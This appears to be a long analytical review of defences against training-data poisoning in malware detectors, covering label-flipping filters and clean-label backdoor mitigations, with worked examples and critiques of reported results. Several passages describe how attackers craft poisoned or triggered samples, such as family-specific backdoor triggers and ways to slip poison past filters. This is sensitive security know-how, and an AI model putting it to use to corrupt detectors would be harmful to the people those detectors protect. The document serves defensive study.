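| Classifier | No attack | Middle attacker, no defence | Middle attacker, with defence | Strongest attacker, no defence | Strongest attacker, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 94.95% | 72.50% | 92.40% | 64.30% | 89.30% |
| Random forest | 96.35% | 76.40% | 92.00% | 67.85% | 88.85% |
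| k-NN | 95.80% | 84.40% | 92.90% | 72.00% | 90.45% |

Chen and colleagues say, including in their abstract, that the defence raises accuracy by at least 15% for each classifier. This is true only against the strongest attacker, where the SVM gains 25 percentage points, the random forest 21 and k-NN about 18. Against the middle attacker, the SVM gains about 20 points and the random forest about 16, but k-NN gains only 8.5. Against the weak attacker, no classifier gains more than 1.4 points, because the attack had reduced accuracy very little.

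The camouflage detector undid most, but not all, of the damage from the strongest attack. Of 2,000 malicious test apps, the SVM missed 98 without an attack, 1,252 under the strongest attack, and 252 under the same attack with the detector switched on, which is still more than twice as many as without an attack.

Under the strongest attack, other detectors missed more malware than the 62.60% that KuafuDet missed without its filter. Drebin missed 75.20%, DroidAPIMiner 80.05% and MaMaDroid 68.95%. MaMaDroid relies on sequences of calls, so the researchers had to alter those sequences instead of single features.

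The amount of poison was probably large. Chen and colleagues mention thousands of crafted apps but give no exact share for these results. Two thousand would be 12.5% of the training set, compared with the 3% that Koh and colleagues allowed their attacker. Most outsiders would struggle to control 12.5% of a company's data. But a large batch gives the filter more poisoned apps to find, and the tests don't show whether the filter would catch a few dozen apps meant to protect one malware family.

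The ranking of the three classifiers is also less informative than it looks. k-NN did best under attack, which the researchers attributed to its resistance to random noise. But the survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) points out that the method for crafting the samples follows the classifier's gradient (the direction in which its answer changes fastest), and neither random forests nor k-NN have one. It reports that the researchers crafted the samples against the SVM. If they reused those samples on k-NN and the random forest, these two faced an attack designed for a different classifier.

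The survey also classifies the attack as a feature-space attack. The researchers changed the rows of numbers that represent apps and tried to choose changes that a working app could contain, but they left an exact method for turning the altered rows back into real malware to future work.

### Estimating the false positives

Chen and colleagues reported accuracy and the share of malware missed, but no false positive rate. If half the test apps are benign, the overall error is the average of the two error rates, so

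false positive rate = 2 × (100% − accuracy) − share of malware missed.

For the SVM without an attack, this gives 2 × 5.05% − 4.90% = 5.2%. The other derived rates are:

| Classifier | No attack | Strongest attacker, no defence | Strongest attacker, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 5.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Random forest | 4.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| k-NN | 5.0% | 10.6% | 7.5% |

If the test set really contained 2,400 benign apps, the rates would be 4.6% to 5.2% without an attack and 7.8% to 9.1% under the strongest attack with the defence in place, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

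Another experiment gives a similar result. With 50 benign apps for each malicious one, accuracy was 93.75%, or about 3.2 errors in every 51 apps. At most one of these errors can be a missed piece of malware, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 3.2 of the 50 benign apps, a false positive rate of 4.4% to 6.4%.

A program that called every app benign would be right 98% of the time on the same mixture, which is better than the 93.75% that Chen and colleagues present as a sign that KuafuDet copes well with unbalanced data. If an app store received 1,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps, a detector with the SVM's error rates from the test without an attack would catch about 950 of the malicious apps and block about 2,600 harmless ones. Few stores could use such a detector without people reviewing its decisions.

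The derived rates suggest that the filter didn't cause the rise in false positives, because under the strongest attack the rates were as high or higher without the defence. This evidence is indirect, since Chen and colleagues don't say how many training apps the camouflage detector relabelled or how many of those were clean. The detector's recall, precision and number of false alarms are unknown.

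The researchers also compared KuafuDet with commercial antivirus engines on 1,000 malicious apps. KuafuDet caught 96.20% of them, while the best engine, ESET-NOD32, caught 79.50%. The test included no benign apps, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. KuafuDet had also probably trained on some of the malware. A hundred of the apps came from Contagio, a malware collection that had supplied 340 apps in total, 300 of which were in the main training set. Unless the researchers retrained KuafuDet for this comparison, its training data included at least 60 of the hundred.

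### Poisoning or evasion

These experiments may not have measured poisoning. Chen and colleagues define their attack as a change δ to an app *x* such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*). The classifier *f* is the same on both sides, so the formula describes evasion as Kozák and Jureček define it. The real apps that motivated the study, such as SecondLock, had also evaded a trained classifier, and nobody had shown that they harmed its training.

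Elsewhere Chen and colleagues write plainly of adding crafted samples to the training set, and *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* classes the attack as poisoning with crafted malware labelled benign. Chen and colleagues' results leave some doubt about this. The SVM's derived false positive rate is 5.2% without an attack and under the weak and middle attackers, with or without the defence. For k-NN it is 5.0% in all five cases. The test set has 2,000 benign apps, so the SVM misclassified exactly 104 of them in every case, and k-NN exactly 100.

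Training on different data normally changes at least a few verdicts. If the researchers had altered only the malicious test apps and left the classifier unchanged, the verdicts on benign apps would have stayed the same. That would explain the undefended results under the weak and middle attackers, but not why the rates also stay the same after the defence retrains the classifier, or why they rise under the strongest attacker.

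If the attack was really evasion, the accuracy gains would come from the camouflage detector finding disguised malware, labelling it correctly and adding it to the training set, which Kozák and Jureček call adversarial training. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the filter can clean a training set that an attacker has already corrupted.

### Whether the references are clean

KuafuDet depends on its reference apps being genuine, which Chen and colleagues state as an assumption. But these apps come from a classifier trained on data that may contain poison, and malware with enough benign features can end up far on the benign side of its decision boundary.

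Suppose a simple linear classifier adds 1 point for each feature typical of malware and subtracts 1 for each feature typical of benign apps. A harmless app with 2 malware features and 12 benign features scores −10. A malicious app with 10 malware features and 25 benign features scores −15, so the classifier is more confident that the malicious app is benign than that the harmless one is. If an attacker gets several such malicious apps into the training set, some could become reference examples of benign apps.

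The experiments didn't test this. The method used to craft the apps stopped changing an app once the classifier got it wrong or the changes reached a limit, so many of the crafted apps would have ended up just across the boundary, where the filter doesn't draw its references. An attacker who knew how KuafuDet worked would have reason to keep changing an app past that point.

People pick the final references by hand, which may offer some protection. But Chen and colleagues don't say that anyone ran the chosen apps or examined their code, and camouflaged malware is meant to look normal in a list of features. It would be safer for experts to verify the references, but that would take the labour that KuafuDet tries to avoid.

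The researchers also say that they kept the similarity measures separate from the classifier because attackers may know something about the training data. This helps somewhat, since the filter's result for an app can differ from the classifier's. But the classifier still determines which apps the filter uses for comparison, so an attacker who corrupts the classifier can also influence the filter.

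### Secret thresholds and harmless messaging apps

Chen and colleagues accept that attackers could estimate the similarity thresholds, but argue that it would be hard to work out which reference apps they had chosen. The thresholds also change with the references, they say, so an attacker would have to keep starting again. Koh and colleagues had found that secrecy helped somewhat when their attacker guessed the defender's training method wrongly. But secrecy prevents other researchers from testing the filter against an attacker who knows it, and none of the three attackers that Chen and colleagues simulated tried to get past the camouflage detector.

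A second reply is that the attacker's feature sets must not overlap too much if they are to stay below a Jaccard threshold, and finding the largest possible group of such sets is an open problem. This is weak protection, because an attacker doesn't need the largest group and may need only a few apps that pass the filter.

On the project's web page, *KuafuDet*, Chen, Xue and colleagues offer their malware and results to researchers who ask by email. But they couldn't share 4,500 of the 10,400 malicious apps, which came from the company Pwnzen Infotech under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can check only part of the work.

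They also admit that the filter makes mistakes on harmless apps, such as text-messaging apps. A genuine messaging app reads contacts, sends texts and may start when the phone does, so in the invented example above it could match the malicious reference as closely as the malware does. The camouflage detector would then relabel it as malware.

Retraining could make this worse. A classifier that has learned from one mislabelled messaging app is more likely to classify the next one as malicious. After several rounds, genuine messaging apps could be among the cases it most confidently classifies as malicious, and so become references themselves. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for each round, so it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

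KuafuDet assumes that attackers will disguise malware and that honest developers have no reason to make harmless apps look malicious. But a dishonest competitor might want a rival's harmless app to look malicious so that it gets blocked. The camouflage detector changes labels only from benign to malicious, so it can't correct harmless apps that are falsely labelled as malware. The competitor could submit malware built to resemble the rival's app, and if the classifier became confident enough about that malware for it to be used as a reference, the detector might relabel the rival's app as malicious too.

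## Relabelling by nearest neighbours

KuafuDet only changes labels from benign to malicious, and people have to pick its reference apps. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed a simpler rule that gives each training sample the label most of its nearest neighbours have. This rule can change labels in either direction and needs no references.

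The defender chooses the number of neighbours, k, and a threshold η between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each training sample, find the k other samples closest to it by Euclidean distance.
2. Find the most common label among them and the share of them that carry it.
3. If that share is at least η, give the sample this label. Otherwise leave its label alone.
4. If desired, repeat until no label changes.

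If *S*ᵢ is the set of neighbours of sample *i*, conf(*S*ᵢ) is the share with the most common label and mode(*S*ᵢ) is that label, the new label is

*y*′ᵢ = mode(*S*ᵢ) if conf(*S*ᵢ) ≥ η, and *y*′ᵢ = *y*ᵢ otherwise.

Paudice and colleagues expected attackers to flip labels far from the decision boundary, where a flip does the most damage. A sample there usually has correctly labelled neighbours, so their vote should restore its correct label.

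With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 has no effect. The more common of two labels always has at least half the votes, so the condition in step 3 is always true and every sample takes its neighbours' majority label, regardless of its own. The classifier therefore trains on labels chosen by a k-NN vote. If k is odd, the samples whose labels change are exactly those that Wilson's 1972 rule would delete. If k is even, a tied vote also passes the threshold, and the published algorithm gives no rule for breaking the tie.

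### An example over two rounds

Suppose that a single number describes each app, k is 3 and η is 0.5. There are eleven apps:

- four benign apps at 1, 2, 3 and 4
- three malicious apps from a rare family at 5.2, 6.5 and 8
- four malicious apps from a common family at 20, 21, 22 and 23

An attacker has flipped the label of the app at 21 to benign. The other ten labels are correct.

| App | True class | Starting label | After round 1 | After round 2 |
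|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common family, at 21 | Malicious | Benign | Malicious | Malicious |
| Rare family, at 5.2 | Malicious | Malicious | Benign | Benign |
| Rare family, at 6.5 | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | Benign |
| Rare family, at 8 | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | Benign |

In round 1, all three neighbours of the app at 21 are malicious, so the filter repairs its label. But the rare app at 5.2 has two benign neighbours, at 3 and 4, and one malicious neighbour, at 6.5, so the filter wrongly relabels it as benign. The other two rare apps keep their labels because each has the other and the app at 5.2 among its three neighbours.

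In round 2, the app at 5.2 counts as benign. The apps at 6.5 and 8 now each have two benign neighbours, so the filter relabels them too. A third round changes nothing. The number of wrong labels in the training set has grown from one to three, and a classifier trained on it will learn to classify the rare family as benign.

The process doesn't always settle. If the attacker had flipped the labels of the apps at both 21 and 22, and the filter updated all the labels at once, all four apps in the common family would change label in every round.

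### Choosing k and the threshold

Suppose an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random in a region where all the samples belong to one class, and k is 5. The binomial distribution gives the expected result of one round:

| Threshold | Neighbours that must agree | Flipped labels repaired | Correct labels broken | Labels wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
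| 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Requiring unanimity among the neighbours changes almost no correct labels but leaves two thirds of the flipped labels in place. In this case, a threshold of 0.8 leaves as many wrong labels as 0.5 but changes far fewer correct ones.

A larger k averages out more of the random flips. With a majority vote and the same 20% of flips, about 10.4% of labels are wrong after one round when k is 3, and 0.4% when k is 15. But a larger k hurts small groups. When k is 15, a sample keeps its label only if at least eight neighbours share it. If a malware family of eight or fewer is surrounded by benign apps, all its members will be relabelled as benign, because each has at most seven relatives.

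Paudice and colleagues measured the same trade-offs on a dataset of breast tumours. Larger values of k worked better when there was a lot of poison, and smaller ones were slightly better when there was little or none. The threshold mattered more than k. High thresholds let more of the attack through, while low ones did slightly worse on clean data.

### How well it worked

Their main experiments used three datasets: the breast tumours (569 samples), handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST (13,007) and the Spambase emails (4,100). For each, they drew 100 training samples and 100 validation samples at random, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten draws. The classifier was linear, and η was 0.5.

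The simulated attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The attacker tried flipping each label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, kept the most harmful flip and repeated this with the remaining labels. Flipping 20 of 100 labels this way takes 1,810 training runs, which may be one reason the training sets were so small.

With 20% of the labels flipped, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the tumour data, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. Relabelling brought the error back to about its pre-attack level on the tumour data and Spambase, and to slightly above it on MNIST. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

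These results are good, but 100 emails are very few compared with a real spam filter's training data. The defence also benefited from validation samples that the attacker couldn't touch, which the researchers used to choose k. There were as many of these as there were training samples, so the defender could have trained on the clean samples alone, an objection that Koh and colleagues raised to large verified sets. The attack also took no account of the filter, so it wasn't designed to flip groups of similar samples that would outvote the true labels.

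### When malware is rare

Paudice and colleagues accepted that the filter would relabel some genuine samples where the classes overlap. They expected these mistakes to affect a similar fraction of each class and so do the classifier little harm. Their datasets were too balanced to test this properly, with the smaller class making up 37% of the tumours, 48% of the MNIST digits and 40% of Spambase. Malware is often much rarer, making up 4.3% of the apps in the collection used to build the Android detector Drebin.

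In a region of 1,000 apps where malicious and benign ones are completely mixed, with k = 5 and η = 0.5, the filter relabels about half of each class if half the apps are malicious, and the claim holds. If only 100 are malicious, a malicious app keeps its label only when at least three of its five neighbours are also malicious, which happens 0.9% of the time. The filter then relabels about 99 of the 100 malicious apps as benign, but only about 8 of the 900 benign apps as malicious.

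Even at the strictest threshold, where all five neighbours must agree, the filter relabels about 59 of the 100 malicious apps and almost certainly none of the benign ones. Its mistakes in a mixed region fall on whichever class is rare there, which for most malware detectors is the malware.

Complete mixing is an extreme case, since good features separate most malware from most benign apps. But the same thing can happen on a small scale around any rare malware family that resembles benign apps, as in the eleven-app example.

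### Android apps and flips between the classes

Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) got much worse results when they tested k-NN relabelling on three collections of Android apps in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*. Their attack sorts the training apps into two clusters and calculates each app's silhouette value, which compares its distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. The attack flips the labels of apps with values of zero or less, which are at least as close to the other cluster as to their own. These apps tend to lie between the clusters, where neighbours disagree and a vote is least reliable.

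They proposed two alternatives. Both are semi-supervised, meaning that they learn from a small labelled set together with a larger set whose labels they don't trust:

- **Label-based defence (LSD).** Two algorithms, label propagation and label spreading, pass labels from a validation set to the training apps through a network that connects each app to its nearest neighbours. A neural network trained on the validation set also predicts each app's label. The final label is the result of a vote between these three predictions and the app's existing label.
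- **Clustering-based defence (CSD).** A neural network trained on the validation set predicts the training labels. The defence then adds the training apps to the validation set one at a time, and keeps an app and its predicted label if four measures of how well the data cluster hardly change.

The table gives the accuracy of a neural network that uses only features about API calls.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack | k-NN relabelling | LSD | CSD |
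|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 98.5% | 83.4% | 82.7% | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| Contagio | 98.0% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 88.9% | 98.0% |
| Genome | 99.5% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 99.0% |

Taheri and colleagues repeated the test with permissions and with intents as features, for a total of nine combinations. The attack reduced accuracy by between 2 and 27 percentage points. k-NN relabelling changed the attacked classifier's accuracy by between −1.2 and +4.4 points, while CSD always came within 2 points of the accuracy without an attack.

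The two new defences still use similarity between apps, but they start from labels that the attack didn't change, which probably explains much of their advantage. Taheri and colleagues used 60% of their data for training and 20% for validation, so the defender had one clean label for every three suspect ones. They didn't report how well a detector trained only on the validation set would have done, so it is hard to tell how much the relabelling added.

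Some of their false positive rates are also hard to interpret. With intents as features on the Drebin data and no attack, they report a false positive rate of 86% and an accuracy of 78%. These figures can't both be right if 96% of the test apps were benign, as in the full Drebin collection, and a false positive was a benign app classified as malicious. The test data may have had a different proportion of benign apps, or the researchers may have counted benign as the positive class.

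### Comparing loss histories

In *Differential Training*, Xu, Li and Deng (2021) try to correct labels without any clean data, assuming only that most labels are right. Their method trains two identical neural networks, one on all the apps and one on a small random sample. For each app in the sample, it records each network's loss (how badly the network's answer matches the app's label) after every pass through the data. The losses from both networks become the app's coordinates in a new space.

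Thirteen outlier detection algorithms, one of them based on nearest neighbours, then vote on whether each app is an outlier in this space. If the majority classify it as an outlier, the method flips its label with a probability of 0.5. The method repeats the whole process with new samples until its estimate of the share of wrong labels stops changing. It is still a similarity-based filter, but it compares how apps behave during training instead of what they contain.

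Xu and colleagues randomly flipped about 10% of the labels in three datasets, each used with a different Android malware detector. The F-score in the table combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that the detector flags. Their paper gives two counts of the wrong labels for Drebin and two of the repairs for DeepRefiner. The table uses the counts that add up.

| Dataset | Wrong labels before | Repaired | Correct labels broken | Wrong labels after | F-score before | F-score after | F-score with true labels |
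|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 5,614 | 5,246 | 343 | 711 | 89.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Drebin | 10,321 | 9,121 | 605 | 1,805 | 73.2% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
| DeepRefiner | 8,835 | 7,947 | 2,230 | 3,118 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The Drebin detector recovered only about half of the performance it had lost, although fewer than 2% of its labels were still wrong, because malware was rare in the training set. The set had roughly 4,400 malicious apps and 99,000 benign ones, so flipping 10% of each labelled about 9,900 benign apps as malware. About seven in ten "malicious" labels were then false. Relabelling left 1,805 wrong labels, equal to about 40% of the number of malicious apps.

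The method is slow. It needed 58 to 77 rounds and between 55 and 102 hours on a desktop computer.

### Combining several detectors

*MalWhiteout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) finds wrong labels in a single pass, using a general technique called confident learning. For each app, a detector that wasn't trained on it first estimates how likely the app is to be malicious. Confident learning then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the apps with that label. If apps labelled malicious have an average malicious probability of 0.8, an app labelled benign that scores 0.9 is probably mislabelled.

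A single detector raises too many false alarms. In an early test with two detectors, 969 of the 989 apps that both flagged had wrong labels (98%), compared with 170 of the 500 that only one flagged (34%). MalWhiteout therefore combines three detectors that use different features. It also groups apps by developer. If more than two thirds of a developer's apps have the same label, it treats the others as mislabelled.

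Wang and colleagues tested MalWhiteout on 5,794 malicious and 5,800 benign apps. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, it reduced wrong labels from 1,160 to 72. With 30% flipped, it reduced them from 3,480 to 598, and a second pass left 330. The researchers also report that MalWhiteout removed 8% to 218% more errors than Differential Training, depending on the test, and ran 70 to 249 times faster.

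### How repeated relabelling spreads errors

The second pass helped MalWhiteout because the first had left about 95% of the labels correct, which gave the detectors better data to learn from. In the eleven-app example, a second round did harm. Ten of the eleven labels were right after round 1, but the one wrong label was enough to turn the vote against the rest of the rare family. Whether another round helps therefore depends more on the labels near each sample than on the overall share of correct labels.

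Differential Training has some protection against this. It flips an outlier's label only half the time and draws a new sample each round, so it has a chance to undo a mistake before the mistake affects many other apps. The protection weakens as the share of wrong labels approaches half. With 45% of the DeepRefiner labels flipped, the method corrected 23,604 wrong labels but flipped 14,795 correct ones, a net reduction in errors of only 22%.

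Later researchers have treated this as a problem in its own right. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, a 2026 paper on sorting Android malware into families, presents a method called Romac as a way to make the labels that a model assigns to its own training data more reliable.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Xu et al. and Wang et al. both tested mainly on labels flipped at random. Random flips are easier to find because they follow no pattern and most of the similar samples keep their correct labels. Xu et al. justify their method with a theorem showing that, in an idealised network, the loss falls more slowly for random labels than for true ones. Neither group tested an attack that flips the label of every sample in one malware family. Such an attack creates a pattern that a network can learn, so the loss may fall quickly for those labels too.

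Real labelling errors are often not random, even without an attacker. MalWhiteout did somewhat worse when Wang and colleagues took their wrong labels from VirusTotal, so that all the errors were malware labelled benign, but it still removed more than half of them. In *Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that MalWhiteout works well on random errors but underperforms on new malware variants that VirusTotal has missed.

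*AndroTruth* (2025), a study of labels for Android malware families, found that errors that followed a pattern did more harm than the same rate of evenly spread errors, and that labels derived from real antivirus engines were more harmful still. A filter's performance on randomly flipped labels is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an attacker.

### Which learners suffer most

The harm from flipped labels also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) flipped 10% and then 20% of the labels at random in a set of 216,352 Windows files and tested eight algorithms. The table shows the accuracy of five of them on the test data.

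| Learner | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

The results are too erratic to rank the learners. The neural network improved by 11 points when a tenth of its labels were wrong, and the support vector machine did better with 20% flipped than with 10%. A decision tree trained on clean labels reached 59.7% accuracy, less than the roughly 65% it would have got by calling every file malicious. The drop for logistic regression is also close to what an unchanged classifier would show if a tenth of the test labels were wrong, although Aryal and colleagues say they left the test data alone.

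In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) tested ten learners more thoroughly, using 8,054 Windows malware samples from seven families and flipping between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. The support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, and the multilayer perceptron did slightly better. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was about as robust. Random forest was among the most accurate learners on clean labels, but its accuracy fell almost linearly as more labels were flipped. The accuracy of XGBoost and LightGBM, two faster versions of gradient boosting, also declined steadily.

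The 60% figure doesn't apply to malware detectors that choose between two classes. With seven families, flipped labels can be spread over six wrong families. If they are spread evenly, a family with 60% of its labels flipped still has the right label on 40% of its samples and each wrong label on only 10%. With two classes, every flip produces the same wrong label, which becomes the majority once more than half are flipped. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on the small families. The four smallest made up 3% of the samples, so a classifier could mislabel all of those samples and still be 97% accurate.

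A robust learner can reduce the need for a filter when the label flips are random. Bhargava and Stamp suggest choosing a learner that withstands flips better, even if it is slightly less accurate on clean data. When an attacker chooses a few flips to protect a single malware family, overall accuracy is a poor guide to which learner is safest.

### When deletion is safer

Wang and colleagues note that deleting the flagged samples is an option for anyone with enough data, and chose relabelling to keep their dataset at full size. Their own counts show what the choice costs:

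| Labels flipped | Action | Samples kept | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Relabel | 11,594 | 72 | 0.6% |
| 10% | Delete | 10,422 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 30% | Relabel | 11,594 | 598 | 5.2% |
| 30% | Delete | 8,192 | 338 | 4.1% |

With 10% of labels flipped, deletion halves the share of wrong labels and discards a tenth of the data. With 30% flipped, it reduces the share by only a fifth and discards 29% of the data, most of which relabelling would have repaired. Deletion is therefore more worthwhile when the filter flags few samples. It is also safer than relabelling when many of the flagged samples are false alarms, because relabelling leaves more wrong labels than doing nothing if fewer than half of the flagged samples are mislabelled.

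Deletion is also a problem for rare malware. In the eleven-app example, deleting samples that lose the vote would remove the whole rare family within two rounds. The classifier would then have no examples of the family, but it wouldn't have learned from three false labels that the family is harmless.

A defender who mainly fears missed malware could relabel samples only from benign to malicious, as KuafuDet does, and have an analyst review any proposed change from malicious to benign.

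## Backdoors whose labels are correct

Relabelling repairs a training set by correcting false labels, but a clean-label backdoor contains none. The attacker gives harmless programs an unusual combination of feature values, called a trigger, and lets them enter the training set correctly labelled as benign. If nearly every training file with the trigger is benign, the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware, which the classifier classifies as benign.

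A k-NN vote usually leaves such files alone, because their neighbours are other benign files, some of them poisoned too. If the vote did relabel them as malicious, the classifier would stop associating the trigger with harmless software, but it might then block any genuine program with the same feature values. A defender therefore has to find the poisoned files by what they contain, and then delete or alter them.

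In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) chose this kind of attack because security companies often take their labels from pools of antivirus engines, which the researchers thought an attacker could not control. Later work on manipulating VirusTotal's verdicts has weakened that argument, but an attacker who submits harmless files doesn't need to manipulate those verdicts.

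The researchers used a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's decisions, and built triggers from influential features that they could change without breaking a program. Every harmless Windows file they altered was still classified as benign, and 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked. When 1% of the training files carried one version of the trigger, a gradient boosting classifier caught only 59% of the malware that carried it, and a neural network only 41%.

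### Protecting a single malware family

A trigger that works for any malware leaves traces in the classifier. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting other people's malware, so they designed a trigger that works only in combination with features the attacker's own malware family already has.

They tested the attack on about 150,000 Android apps and poisoned only 0.1% of the benign ones. For a family called Mobisec, 98% of the malware with the trigger passed as benign, compared with 23% of other malware given the same trigger. When the target family was Tencentprotect, 50% of other malware with the trigger also passed. The attack also worked in functioning apps, with a success rate of 79% to 93% for the three families tested. Even when the defender had two thirds of a family's earlier samples, correctly labelled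 as malware, at least 88% of the triggered samples still passed as benign.

The researchers tested whether a defender could detect a backdoored classifier using MNTD, a detector trained on thousands of clean and backdoored classifiers. MNTD's AUC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor but at most 0.56 against Jigsaw Puzzle.

### Filters from image research

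Most filters for backdoors come from work on images, where the attacker usually also changes the labels. Severi and colleagues adapted two of them to malware and added a general outlier detector. They applied all three to the 32 most important features:

- Spectral signatures find the direction in which the benign samples vary most and remove the 15% that lie farthest along it.
- HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, looks for the tight group that files with the same trigger should form.
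- Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags samples that only a few splits are enough to separate from the rest.

The table shows results for gradient boosting with 6,000 poisoned files among roughly 300,000 benign ones. One trigger used rare feature values, and the other used values that often occur together in benign files.

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Triggered malware caught before | After |
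|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59.4% | 74.2% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Rare values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59.4% | 99.2% |
| Blended values | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Blended values | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| Blended values | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.2% | 83.7% |

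Isolation Forest removed all the poison with rare values, but raised nearly two false alarms for each poisoned file. It found 3% of the poison with the blended trigger. HDBSCAN removed more than a third of the clean benign files and still left most of the poison in place. Even without a filter, the classifier caught 83% of the malware carrying the blended trigger, so concealing the poison made the backdoor less effective.

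Yang and colleagues got similar results from activation clustering, another method from image research. It splits each class into two groups by how its samples activate the last hidden layer of a neural network, and treats a very uneven split as a sign of poison. The malware class always split 4% to 96%, so the method reported it as poisoned, although the attack hadn't touched any malware. The method also flagged some clean benign classes, because genuine apps are so varied that a class can fall into separate groups without an attack.

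### Trusting the data one cluster at a time

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, designed a filter for these conditions. An attacker who wants malware to pass as benign puts the trigger into benign files, so the defender can leave the malicious class alone and search only the benign one. The defence, which the researchers revised in 2025, needs no verified set:

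1. Rank the features by importance and keep only the top 4 or 16.
2. Group the benign samples into clusters by density, using only those features.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a classifier on it together with the malicious samples.
4. Measure the classifier's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the trusted data, 5% at a time, and retrain after each addition.
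5. Stop at 80% and treat the remaining clusters as suspect.
6. Delete the suspect samples, or patch them by overwriting their important features so that the trigger no longer works.

The training data for the classifier in step 3 does not contain the trigger, so the classifier has not learned to associate it with harmless files. Poisoned samples should therefore have a higher loss than ordinary benign samples and stay outside the trusted set.

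Suppose there are 10,000 benign samples. The largest cluster has 2,000, and 16 smaller clusters have 500 each, so each small cluster is 5% of the benign data. If the classifier gives a sample a probability *p* of being benign, its loss is −ln *p*. For simplicity, let *p* be the same for every sample in a cluster. After the first training run, five of the small clusters look like this:

| Cluster | Probability of being benign | Loss |
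|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Games | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Printer drivers | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| A company's in-house tools | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned files | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The office programs have the lowest loss, so the defence adds them to the trusted data, which grows from 2,000 to 2,500 samples. It then trains a new classifier and rescores the other 15 clusters. The scores change from round to round. For example, a classifier that has learned from office programs may become more confident about printer drivers.

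After 12 rounds the trusted data contains 8,000 samples, and four clusters remain. If the poisoned files form one of them, the filter has caught all 500, along with 1,500 clean samples that are probably unusual, like the in-house tools. Its recall is then 100% and its precision 25%. With a fixed stopping point, the defence would flag 2,000 samples even if none were poisoned. Patching is meant to keep some of the value of the clean samples.

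### Results on network traffic and Windows files

For network traffic, Severi, Boboila and colleagues tested the defence on backdoors from their own earlier paper, *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023). In that paper, they showed that triggers in network traffic work even when very little of the training data is poisoned. They also made the triggers stealthier by generating them with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which values tend to occur together.

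| Result | Deletion | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, attack success | 0–6.45% | 0–11% |
| Network traffic, F1 (the F-score) | 86–97% | 91–95% |
| Windows files, attack success | 6–21% | 25–68% |

On network traffic, deletion gave false positive rates between 0.02% and 0.21%. Patching raised the lowest F1 from 86% to 91% because it kept more data for training, but it let more of the attack through.

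On Windows files, patching worked badly. Deletion did better, but in the worst case one in five triggered files still passed. Patching may have done worse because it keeps the poisoned samples in the training set, so the classifier can still learn the backdoor from any part of the trigger outside the overwritten features.

The F1 range of 86% to 97% also applies only to gradient boosting. With a neural network, F1 fell to between 46% and 65%, which is too low for the detector to be of much use even if the backdoor is gone. "Model-agnostic" in the paper's title means that the filter doesn't depend on the type of classifier, but how much F1 falls when it is used clearly does.

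The stealthier trigger caused trouble as well, since between 31% and 65% of its poison passed the filter and stayed in the training data.

### Does poison form small clusters?

The defence depends on poisoned samples being grouped together, outside the largest cluster. Files that share a trigger have identical values in several features, so they are likely to be grouped together. Whether they fall outside the largest cluster is less certain, and depends on how common the trigger's values are among clean files.

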